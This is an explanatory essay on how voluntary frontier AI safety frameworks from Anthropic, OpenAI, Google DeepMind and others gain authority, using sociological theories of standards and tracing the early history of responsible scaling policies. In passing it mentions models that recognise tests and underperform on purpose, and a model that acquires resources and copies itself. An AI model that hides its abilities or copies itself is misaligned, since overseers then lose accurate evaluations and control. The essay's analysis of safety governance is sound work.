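# How voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks gain authority and enrol other actors

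## What frontier safety frameworks are and what authority means here

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if the tests find any. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had such a document, more than double the number at the start of that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

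Companies use different names for these documents, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI). No law required them to write the early ones. Company staff chose which dangers to look for, what level of model capability should cause alarm, and how to respond. The frameworks have since become a reference for people who had no part in writing them. Evaluators have begun to work by them, raters to score them, and legislators to require them.

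### The parts of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve documents and found nine recurring elements. By METR's count, six of the twelve had all nine.

Each framework has a short list of dangers. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Automated research is included because a model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up progress so much that the other dangers would arrive before anyone was ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of about 2021,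 and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It removed persuasion from its list in 2025 because persuasion did not meet those criteria, while Google still has a category for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

For each danger, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two levels: a "High" model significantly increases an existing risk, and a "Critical" model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" as the smallest sets of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Because thresholds concern what a model can do, a developer can in principle act on them before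 anyone is hurt.

Evaluations are the tests that indicate whether a model has reached a threshold. They can easily understate the danger, because someone intent on misuse may work harder to draw out an ability than the company's testers did. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Only seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison said they intended to draw out a model's full abilities in testing.

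Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can strip out its refusals. Google and Anthropic both refer to a scale of security levels from RAND, a US research organisation, whose higher levels protect against better-resourced attackers. Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with a model that the company still controls. Those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include automatic filters, exemptions from the filters for trusted users, payments to people who find ways round the protections, and intelligence gathering on likely attackers.

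Some frameworks also state when the company will stop developing or releasing a model. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company halts further development until it has specified safeguards that match that level. METR found conditions for halting release in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. A framework may also include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them. OpenAI can use its clause only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that relaxing its safeguards adds no meaningful overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not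 promise to follow alone.

Governance covers who reads the results, who decides and who can object. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The company must seek outside review when a risk report covers a model above its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Google's section on governance is a single paragraph that names no office or committee.

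### A biological weapons commitment, from test to safeguard

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments, in which a company commits to having safeguard Y in place if a model can do X. OpenAI's commitment on biological weapons is a clear example.

The "if" is the High threshold, which a model reaches when it can meaningfully help novices (people with only a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could already find does not qualify.

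Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists develop the tests, which cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The company sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, rather than relying on the score alone. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out the dangerous ability.

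If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have security controls at its High standard, and protections against misuse at the same standard before the model goes to outside users. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, and decide how well that safeguard must work. They might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors catch offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Staff put this case in a Safeguards Report, which the advisory group uses to recommend release, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

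This procedure relies on judgement at both ends, since no number defines "meaningful" help or safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Singhal (2026) criticises this reliance on the developer's judgement in *The Conscience Fallacy*. The developer picks the risks, sets the thresholds and finds its own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question decides which risks are tolerable, a decision Singhal argues belongs to society. Singhal accepts that the safeguards are necessary and leaves open how well they work. The criticism is a fair description of OpenAI's procedure, because the company may bring in outside testers and experts, but it decides when to do so and they have no vote.

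The tests may also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their testing could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. A newer concern is that a model may recognise a test and perform below its real ability. OpenAI listed this as a research topic in 2025. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a section on it in the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, alongside threat modelling, comparison with the capability levels and independent external testing.

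### The main developers and their current versions

Companies revise their frameworks often, so a claim about one needs to specify the version. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026.

| Developer | Framework | First publication | Version as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (beta) | 2 (15 April 2025) |
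| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, formerly Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 2.1 (October 2026) |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its framework as current on its policy page, updated on 2 December. OpenAI (2023) introduced its framework as "a living document", but in November 2026 Singhal still cites the April 2025 edition, in a reference list that includes the new title and version of Meta's framework. Version 3.1 of Google's framework was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

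METR's December 2025 list has eight more companies. Microsoft has a Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework, xAI a Risk Management Framework and NVIDIA a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. The others are Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

### Three things that authority can mean

A document has authority when other people treat it as the reference for what to do, whether or not the law requires them to. A frontier safety framework can have authority because other companies copy it, outsiders rely on it, or a public body can enforce it, and any one of these can be true without the others.

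Anthropic (2026), in its history of its safety policy, says it aimed to create a framework that "others might draw inspiration from". Rivals' footnotes show this borrowing. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Google DeepMind (2024) presented its first edition as following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". Its 2026 edition opens with the "core components" of such frameworks, as though they were already an established type of document, and refers readers to METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. This copying spreads the form of the frameworks, but it does not necessarily mean that anyone has checked whether the original thresholds were right.

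Outsiders rely on frameworks differently. An evaluator may design tests around a company's thresholds, or a rater may score the company against its own promises. Sociologists call this enrolment, which means accepting a role that someone else's project has defined. Anthropic's policy defines one such role, the external reviewer, who receives the company's risk report and comments publicly on its reasoning and redactions. People can rely on a framework without approving of it. METR's *Published company policies* is an index of the frameworks with a warning that inclusion is not endorsement, and METR hopes it will encourage comparison and critique. But a critic who uses the index still starts from the dangers and thresholds the companies chose.

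Whether a framework can be enforced depends on law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes company frameworks as a foundation for that act and for laws in New York and the EU. However, the document with legal force may not be a company's best-known one. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the California law in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework, parts of which go beyond those requirements, remains its foundation.

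Where no law applies, a company can drop a promise by removing it from its framework. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise its policy and had said so, though people could easily get the impression that it was a binding commitment. A framework can therefore be widely imitated and closely studied while the company that wrote it remains free to change it.

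### Convergence and consensus

Convergence is growing similarity between frameworks in form or content, whatever its cause. Consensus is agreement on substance that people reach by judging the evidence for themselves. Because frameworks can grow similar for other reasons, convergence does not prove consensus.

Suppose twelve companies had separately studied the evidence on biological weapons and all settled on the same threshold, meaningful help to novices. Their agreement would be a good reason to trust the threshold, because twelve separate studies are unlikely to share the same mistake. If instead one company had done the study and the other eleven had adapted its text, the documents would look just as similar, but only one study would support the threshold.

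The actual frameworks lie between these cases. Companies record borrowing in their footnotes, and METR offers them sample drafts and advice. Legal texts add pressure in the same direction. California's law requires developers to describe their thresholds, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk by what models can do. When a law prescribes a feature, its presence in a framework is weak evidence of what the company believes.

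A company that borrows a rival's threshold may still agree with it, because its own specialists may have examined it and found it sound. OpenAI attributes its 2025 revision to its own threat modelling and outside consultations as well as to its peers' documents. Companies can also use the same wording and disagree, and Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Similar wording therefore does not settle whether companies agree. Better evidence would be the reasons they give, what they do when a commitment becomes burdensome, and whether specialists with no stake in the documents reach the same view.

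The frameworks raise three questions: how they spread from one company to an industry and into law, whose interests they serve, and what their similarity shows about agreement on safety. Research on standards offers possible explanations, which can be tested against the record of adoption, the work of evaluators and raters, and companies' conduct under their own commitments. Comparisons between frameworks and between successive versions, the texts of the laws, and expert views help distinguish agreement from imitation and show who benefits.

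## Theories of how shared documents and standards gain authority

Sociologists were studying how documents and standards win acceptance decades before the first frontier safety framework, and four of their theories are useful here. Two, from the study of science, concern how people with different aims come to work around the same object or question. The other two, from the study of organisations, concern why companies in the same field become similar and why what they write down can differ from what they do. In all four, a document can gain authority even if the people who use it do not agree that it is right.

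### Boundary objects

In 1908 Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. She paid for the building and the salaries, approved the expeditions, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. She wanted a record of California's wildlife before settlement destroyed it, while Joseph Grinnell, the director she hired, wanted to show how changes in the environment drive natural selection. For that he needed decades of exact data on which animals lived where.

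*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines how people with different aims built a working research collection at a university museum. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and wanted recognition for their conservation work, trappers cared about the price of a skin, and university administrators judged the museum by the money and prestige it brought in. Star and Griesemer found that these groups never had to agree on what the collection was for, and wrote that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work."

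Part of their explanation is standard methods. Grinnell gave collectors exact rules for preserving an animal, labelling it, and recording its habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. An amateur could follow the rules without knowing any evolutionary theory. The rules covered how to collect but not why, so differences of belief seldom got in the way. Grinnell had to make them strict enough for the data to be usable but easy enough that people would still collect for him. He did not always succeed. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop a trapper from hitting an animal on the head, which broke the skull.

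The rest of Star and Griesemer's explanation is the boundary object, their name for something that groups with different aims can all use because it is loose enough to fit each group's needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise. It has little fixed content when groups use it together, and each group adds detail for its own work. California was one example. Collectors and conservationists drew maps of the state with trails and campsites. Biologists drew the same outline but shaded it by ecological "life zones", and nobody had to decide which map was correct.

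Star and Griesemer distinguished four kinds of boundary object, and all four have plausible counterparts among safety frameworks.

| Kind | What it is | At the museum | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection that people draw on for their own purposes | The specimen collection | METR's index of company policies |
| Ideal type | A description vague enough to fit many cases | The concept of a species | A threshold such as "meaningful" help to a novice |
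| Coincident boundaries | One outline with different contents | The state of California | A category such as cyberattacks, in which each company sets its own thresholds |
| Standardised form | A fixed format that carries information between sites | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | The published risk report |

If frameworks are boundary objects, their shared parts should stay general while each group keeps a more detailed version for its own use. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is should still be able to use the same framework. Problems should arise when someone tries to make the shared version precise, because that requires choosing between the groups' meanings.

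Samadi (2026) describes something close to this in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, which compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with each other and with guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The company frameworks all name risks, set decision points, tie evidence to action and describe disclosure, but they differ in where they leave the judgement. Anthropic relies heavily on written risk reports and outside comment, OpenAI on thresholds and on leaders who formally accept the remaining risk, and Google DeepMind on a more formal risk-management procedure. A reader who knows one framework can follow another, even though the important decisions happen in different places.

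Star thought that people had overused the idea of a boundary object. In *some thoughts on boundary objects* (1997), she recalled introducing it to answer a specific set of questions, including how people cooperate over time when they define a shared object differently. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), she listed three components of the original concept: different groups can interpret the object differently; its structure comes from the information and working arrangements the groups need; and people move back and forth between the loose common version and their own tailored ones. She complained that most later users had taken only the first component, and warned that the concept does not work at every scale.

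Her complaint is a useful check on the best-known application of the idea to AI, Wang's (2024) *Contesting AI Safety*, which argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as preventing unintended harm, including discrimination, through independent audits and limits on data use. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed soon after Wang wrote, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang also points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which safety covered issues from civil rights to biosecurity, and to US controls on chip exports, which officials could present as a safety measure although they were mostly about competition with China.

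According to Wang, a loosely defined shared word lets groups work together, but it can also hide the choice between their aims. For example, rivalry with China may add to catastrophic risk as much as reduce it, and that trade-off is hard to see when both sides of it are called "safety". Wang wants people to treat the meaning of safety as open to political argument.

Wang makes a good case that the term is flexible, but the case that it meets Star's other two conditions is weaker. The Blueprint and SB 1047 used the same word, but the groups that wrote them had no shared work in which the word had to carry information from one group to another, as a specimen label did. A frontier safety framework is a better candidate because company staff, evaluators and regulators handle the same thresholds and reports, and each group has to turn them into something it can use, such as a test, a score or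 a legal filing.

Safety cases may also serve as boundary objects. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework provides for one when a model has reached a critical capability level. A participant in one online discussion of boundary objects suggested that safety cases could bring together technical approaches to AI safety that had developed mostly in isolation. A security engineer and a researcher who studies a model's internal workings could each supply part of the argument without agreeing on whose part matters more.

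This fits Star's full concept fairly well. The important difference is that Grinnell's museum collectors never had to agree on a specimen's purpose, whereas people read a safety case to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model. If the contributors disagree about whether the whole argument holds, one view has to prevail, and the loose common version doesn't help decide which. The same is true of a framework when a model may have crossed a threshold.

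### Translation

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, describes how one party tries to make itself indispensable to others. His case is an attempt to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. The fishery at Brest had almost disappeared, and catches at St Brieuc were falling. Three researchers had seen growers in Japan hang collectors in the sea, where scallop larvae attached themselves and grew, safe from predators, until they were large enough to go back to the seabed. In 1972 a conference in Brest discussed whether this could work in France, but nobody knew whether the French species would attach itself to anything.

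Callon divides what the researchers did next into four overlapping "moments". In the first, problematisation, they defined the problem and the parties it concerned. In their account, the fishermen wanted to protect their long-term income, other scientists wanted to learn about a neglected species, and the scallops wanted to survive. (Callon uses the same vocabulary for scallops and people so that he does not decide in advance which of them shaped the outcome.) The researchers argued that all three goals depended on first finding out how the larvae attach. That made their research an obligatory passage point, a step that others must go through to get what they want.

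Callon uses the word "interessement" for the devices that hold allies in place by weakening their ties to anyone who would define them differently. In his study, researchers used nets to keep starfish away from scallop larvae. They also held meetings with the fishermen's representatives and showed them graphs of the falling stock.

If the devices work, the others accept their roles and are enrolled. Enrolling them took bargaining. The researchers found that larvae attached better where currents were weak and grew more slowly on straw or broom, so they adjusted the collectors. Their scientific colleagues accepted the results on condition that the researchers credited earlier work. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

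Mobilisation is the moment at which a few come to represent many. About a hundred larvae represented every scallop in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishing community. By November 1974 the three researchers could present tables and curves in a lecture hall in Brest and speak for both the scallops and the fishing community. Callon was wary of this, writing that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak."

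The alliance then broke down. In later years the collectors stayed empty, which the researchers attributed to water temperature, currents, predators and disease. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen took the scallops from the first experiment out of their protected area, although the fishermen's delegates had supported the restocking plan without reservation. Other scientists began to doubt the results, as did the researchers' laboratory director and funders.

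The same story can be retold with frameworks. A company proposes that catastrophic risk depends on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If others accept this, then a regulator who wants safe models, an evaluator who wants influence and a rival who wants a good reputation all need a test for that threshold, and the evaluation becomes an obligatory passage point. Access to models might serve as interessement, since an evaluator who spends the year testing for one company's thresholds has less time to develop a different approach, such as licensing or a halt to development. In mobilisation, a set of test results would stand for everything a model might do, and a handful of signatures would stand for an industry. Anthropic said it hoped others would draw inspiration from its policy, which is consistent with this account, although hoping others will imitate a policy falls well short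 of making oneself indispensable to them.

The failure may be the most useful part of the comparison. Both kinds of representation that Callon's researchers relied on failed. A hundred larvae proved a poor guide to what the others would do, just as a model's performance in testing may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, particularly if it can recognise a test. The fishermen broke their delegates' promise once a good catch was within reach, and a company may likewise break its safety team's promise when a rival has just released a better model. On Callon's account, this kind of authority lasts only while the people and things being spoken for keep behaving as described.

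Star and Griesemer thought that Callon's model showed only one manager's viewpoint because it funnelled everyone through a single passage point. At the Berkeley museum, several parties were trying to make their own work indispensable at the same time. One can test which account fits safety frameworks better by checking who shapes them. Callon's model fits better if only the companies can change the thresholds and everyone else adapts, while the museum is the better comparison if evaluators, regulators and researchers have each changed the documents to suit their own work.

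### Who bears the cost of a standard

Both of these studies are mostly about the people in charge. Star and Griesemer admitted this of theirs, and explained that the university had kept the administrators' records in its central archives, while the amateur collectors' records were scattered. Star took up the problem in an essay about power and conventions in Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). She set out the complaint that accounts like Callon's are "biased toward the point of view of the victors", because they credit a central figure with work that secretaries, wives and laboratory technicians did, and contain little about people whom the network never managed to include.

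Her example was her own allergy to onions. When she ordered a hamburger without onions at McDonald's, it took forty-five minutes, while the staff quickly served everyone around her. The same thing happened at another branch. After that she ordered the standard hamburger, took an extra plastic knife and scraped the onions off. The system worked well for almost everyone, but the person it did not fit had to do extra work, which would not appear in a history of how McDonald's succeeded.

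Star did not believe that more options would solve the problem. McDonald's added salad bars once there were enough dieters to affect sales, but some group will always be too small to do so. People who never eat there still live in a landscape that the chain has changed. *Reckoning with Standards* (Star and Lampland, 2009) later made the general point that "one person's well-fitting standard may be another's impossible nightmare."

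A harm that fits none of a safety framework's categories is the equivalent of the onion allergy. Wang recalls that at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, the US Vice President, Kamala Harris, asked whether an abusive partner's deepfake photographs are not "existential" for the woman he threatens. Such photographs fall far below the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That alone is no criticism of the definition, since a policy on catastrophes has to leave out most harms, and other rules may cover them. But someone who wants the company to act on an excluded harm has to restate it as a testable threshold or argue from outside the process, which is work that people with a listed concern do not have to do.

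Star's essay also explains why standards last. Red did not have to mean "stop", but so many things now depend on it that changing it would be practically impossible. Newcomers join an established standard because they benefit from what others have built around it. An early capability threshold could persist in the same way, because evaluators have written tests for it and lawyers have put it into documents. It could last even if nobody would choose it today, so its long survival would be poor evidence that it was right.

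### Isomorphism

The theories so far explain how outsiders come to use a document, but not why twelve companies have written such similar ones. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked more generally "why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices". According to *Institutional Isomorphism*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the article, they were revisiting Max Weber's fear that bureaucracy, as an efficient means of control, would become an "iron cage" from which nobody could escape. Their own explanation did not depend on efficiency.

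DiMaggio and Powell use the term "isomorphism" for the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike, and they identified three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure comes from organisations on which a company depends and from society's expectations. The definition that CPCRN, a network of cancer-prevention researchers, quotes from them includes informal as well as formal pressure, so a large customer can exert it as well as a legislature. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when an organisation that does not know what will work copies one that seems to be doing well. One of their examples is Japan's government in the late nineteenth century, which sent officials abroad to study French courts and the British navy before it built its own. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members define how to do their work and take those ideas with them from job to job.

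Frontier AI companies seem exposed to all three of the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell say make organisations more alike. They depend on governments and large customers. They face dangers that nobody has measured well, and organisations should be most tempted to imitate each other under such uncertainty. Their safety staff come from a small field, read the same papers and sometimes move between the companies. DiMaggio and Powell would therefore expect the frameworks to grow alike whether or not the shared features reduce risk.

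A simpler explanation for the similarity between frameworks is that the companies have the same problem. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that early organisation theorists explained similarity this way, as the result of organisations in one environment each looking for the form that suited it best. Samadi reasons similarly that once a company treats its models as a possible source of severe harm, it needs a procedure as well as a general statement about safety. Any sensible procedure might contain thresholds, tests and safeguards, so the frameworks could look alike even if no company had copied another.

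This explanation accounts for the frameworks' general form better than their details. Twelve companies could plausibly each decide to test models before release, but it is less plausible that they would independently choose the same phrase for the same threshold.

Normative pressure raises a harder problem because it can look like consensus from outside. Specialists at several companies may share a view because each examined the evidence, or because they learned it from the same few teachers and never had a reason to question it. Asking them would not show which explanation is right, since both groups would sincerely say they agree. People with different training, such as biosecurity experts outside the AI field, would be a better check.

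### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, suggested that organisations adopt much of their formal structure, such as departments, policies and procedures, because their society regards it as proper. In return they gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structure works. This would explain why people often ignore formal structure in practice, which had troubled earlier researchers and is puzzling if the structure exists to coordinate work.

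They called such features myths because people take their value for granted without checking it, though the features may still be useful. A recurring example is the American school district, which has to follow detailed rules about teachers' credentials and the classification of students and subjects. If it does, it receives funding almost automatically each year, whatever the students learn.

Some of their other examples closely resemble safety frameworks. A company needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the signs. It may also commission economic analyses that nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and let managers show, after a failure, that they followed a prudent procedure.

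Formal rules of this kind can interfere with the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations deal with this conflict by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between the formal policy and what people do. To keep the gap from causing trouble, organisations avoid close inspection and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". Decoupling can happen without anyone lying, since the people who write the policy may believe in it and those who depart from it may see each departure as a reasonable exception.

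Decoupling should be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge results. Customers can inspect a car, so a manufacturer cannot survive on good procedures alone. It is much harder to judge whether a school has educated someone, and harder still to judge whether a framework has prevented a catastrophe, because if none happens, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed. On Meyer and Rowan's theory, these conditions are close to ideal for a policy that wins approval without changing much. This is a reason to look for decoupling, but it is not evidence that any company practises it.

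Meyer and Rowan also saw that powerful organisations try to turn their own goals and procedures into rules for everybody. In their example, car makers try to influence both public opinion about what makes a good car and the legal standard of an adequate one, and rivals then have to compete on those terms. Later scholars of law developed a related idea, legal endogeneity, in which the meaning of a law comes from the practices of the organisations it regulates.

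Two books help to explain why frameworks contain so many tests and reviews. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when outsiders do not trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed its cost-benefit methods largely because rival agencies and other opponents kept challenging its projects. A number looks impersonal, so it is easier to defend than an expert's opinion, even when producing it required a good deal of opinion. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described the spread of auditing in Britain and argued that auditors often check an organisation's own control systems rather than the underlying work. The organisation then puts its effort into being easy to audit.

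Porter would expect companies under suspicion to prefer dangers they can measure, and OpenAI does require a danger to be measurable before tracking it. But a careful engineer with no critics might want the same thing. Power's argument suggests asking, more specifically, whether any outside reviewer of a framework tested the model or read the company's account of its own tests.

### What each explanation predicts

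Frameworks might resemble each other for four main reasons. The companies may have examined the evidence and agreed. They may have copied one another. Governments, customers or other outsiders may have pushed them in the same direction. Or they may have adopted features that make a company look responsible. DiMaggio and Powell's work covers imitation and outside pressure, and Meyer and Rowan's covers the adoption of features for the sake of appearance. The table below has no columns for boundary objects and translation, because these concepts explain how other people come to rely on a framework and are compatible with any of the four reasons.

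More than one cause can apply to the same company, or even the same sentence. Boxenbaum's review notes that scholars have not properly examined how isomorphism and decoupling affect each other, so there is no established rule for separating them. It makes more sense to apply the table to individual commitments than to whole companies.

Conduct under a commitment that requires sacrifice is the most informative row, because when no sacrifice is required, a company that believes in the commitment and one that adopted it for show will behave the same way. Even when sacrifice is required, keeping the commitment is good evidence of belief only if the company would have faced no legal or contractual penalty for breaking it. Revisions are also hard to interpret, since a company that loosens a threshold may be retreating or may be responding correctly to evidence that the danger was smaller than people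 thought. Telling these apart depends on the reasons the company gives and whether outsiders can check them.

| What to observe | Agreement on evidence | Imitation | Outside pressure | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of thresholds | Precise where evidence is good, openly tentative where it is thin | Same wording and same oddities as an earlier framework | Detailed where a law or customer requires it, thin elsewhere | Impressive in tone, but hard for any test result to trigger |
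| Reasons given | The company's own threat models and data, which others can check | Peers' documents or "industry practice" | A legal text, public pledge or contract | General statements of responsibility |
| Behaviour when a commitment is costly | The company keeps it, or changes it and publishes evidence that the danger is smaller | The company relaxes it after a leading rival does | The company keeps the parts that someone can enforce | The text stays the same while practice departs from it, or staff find that the threshold does not apply |
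| Direction of revisions | Stricter or looser as evidence changes, at several companies for the same reason | Towards the leading company's latest version, after a delay | Towards new legal requirements, close to the deadline | Towards more procedure and fewer promises that outsiders can check |
| Response to outside inspection | The company welcomes tests that could prove it wrong | The company uses the same reviewers and methods as its peers | The company allows what the rules require | Reviewers see documents and have little access to models |

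## How the idea spread among companies

Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, gave the first public explanation of the general idea on 26 September, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

The idea circulated privately before either document came out. Holden Karnofsky, who worked for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy at the time and joined Anthropic in 2025, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he and METR developed it together and pitched it. METR credited much of the content and design to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded METR's parent organisation. Others were already discussing responsible scaling before its designers published a full account of it. In a footnote, METR pointed to some of them, including Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology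 secretary.

METR described a responsible scaling policy as a developer's statement of what level of model capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and of when releasing a model or building a stronger one would be too dangerous. METR's outline already included the main parts of later frameworks, such as thresholds, tests, safeguards, conditions for pausing and outside checks.

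In one of METR's examples, a developer might promise to test regularly whether its models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. If a model showed this ability before security was good enough, the developer would confine it to extremely secure settings or pause development to study the risk. For a model that could automate AI research, METR thought a policy might require an indefinite pause.

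METR also suggested an exception for competition. A developer could keep scaling if it believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI's later competitor clause has a similar purpose but requires OpenAI to judge nearly the opposite, that relaxing its safeguards adds no meaningful risk.

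METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, companies would learn from following them, and regulators could draw on the results. METR did not expect voluntary commitments alone to contain the risk.

### A design for people who disagreed

METR wrote that it intended the policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. It argued that both sides could accept a company's commitment to stop development if tests found a dangerous ability, without changing their forecasts. The tests would find such an ability if the worried side was right, and development would continue if they found nothing, as the sceptics expected. The argument depended on the evaluations being "sufficiently accurate", a condition METR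 added in brackets.

Karnofsky made a fuller version of the case in *We're Not Ready* (2023), published just before the UK's AI safety summit. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, above 10% if developers built transformative AI soon and on the current path. If everyone had agreed with him, he would have wanted a global pause, backed by regulation. But some people thought such risks were far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and others thought the risk was small and cared more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. Karnofsky thought all of them could support a promise to pause under stated conditions, and that a broad coalition would make good regulation easier to win.

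He also considered the danger that governments would treat the policies as sufficient, or simply write them into law. He argued that lawmakers would treat the industry's standards as a minimum if voters wanted strict rules, and that otherwise standards with conditional pauses would be better than nothing. A reader who commented on *We're Not Ready* disputed the need for compromise, because surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. The disagreement was partly about whose support mattered, since companies could adopt a policy at once, while the public would have to act through a legislature.

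METR and Karnofsky describe, in effect, a boundary object that its designers built on purpose. The contributors to the Berkeley museum cooperated without a common aim, and METR planned for that kind of cooperation from the start. The groups shared a general procedure of testing, comparing and then continuing or stopping, and each could attach its own expectations to it.

Expectations of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) differed. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed people who wanted a pause and warned that the policies "could very much live or die right now based on public support". Karnofsky later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The two positions are compatible, because Karnofsky did want regulation that could impose a pause. But someone who read only Hubinger's title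 might have expected companies to pause voluntarily.

On 26 October 2023 METR revised its post to keep the support of people worried about AI. Some readers had feared that people would see the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were possible, and METR now said that it did not intend this. It also softened its claim that adopting a policy "should be" a strong signal that a developer would recognise when scaling had become too dangerous, saying instead that adoption "should ideally be" a signal of how likely the developer was to do so.

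At this stage the policies had only the first of Star's three components, flexible interpretation. The other two could develop only once people were using the policies.

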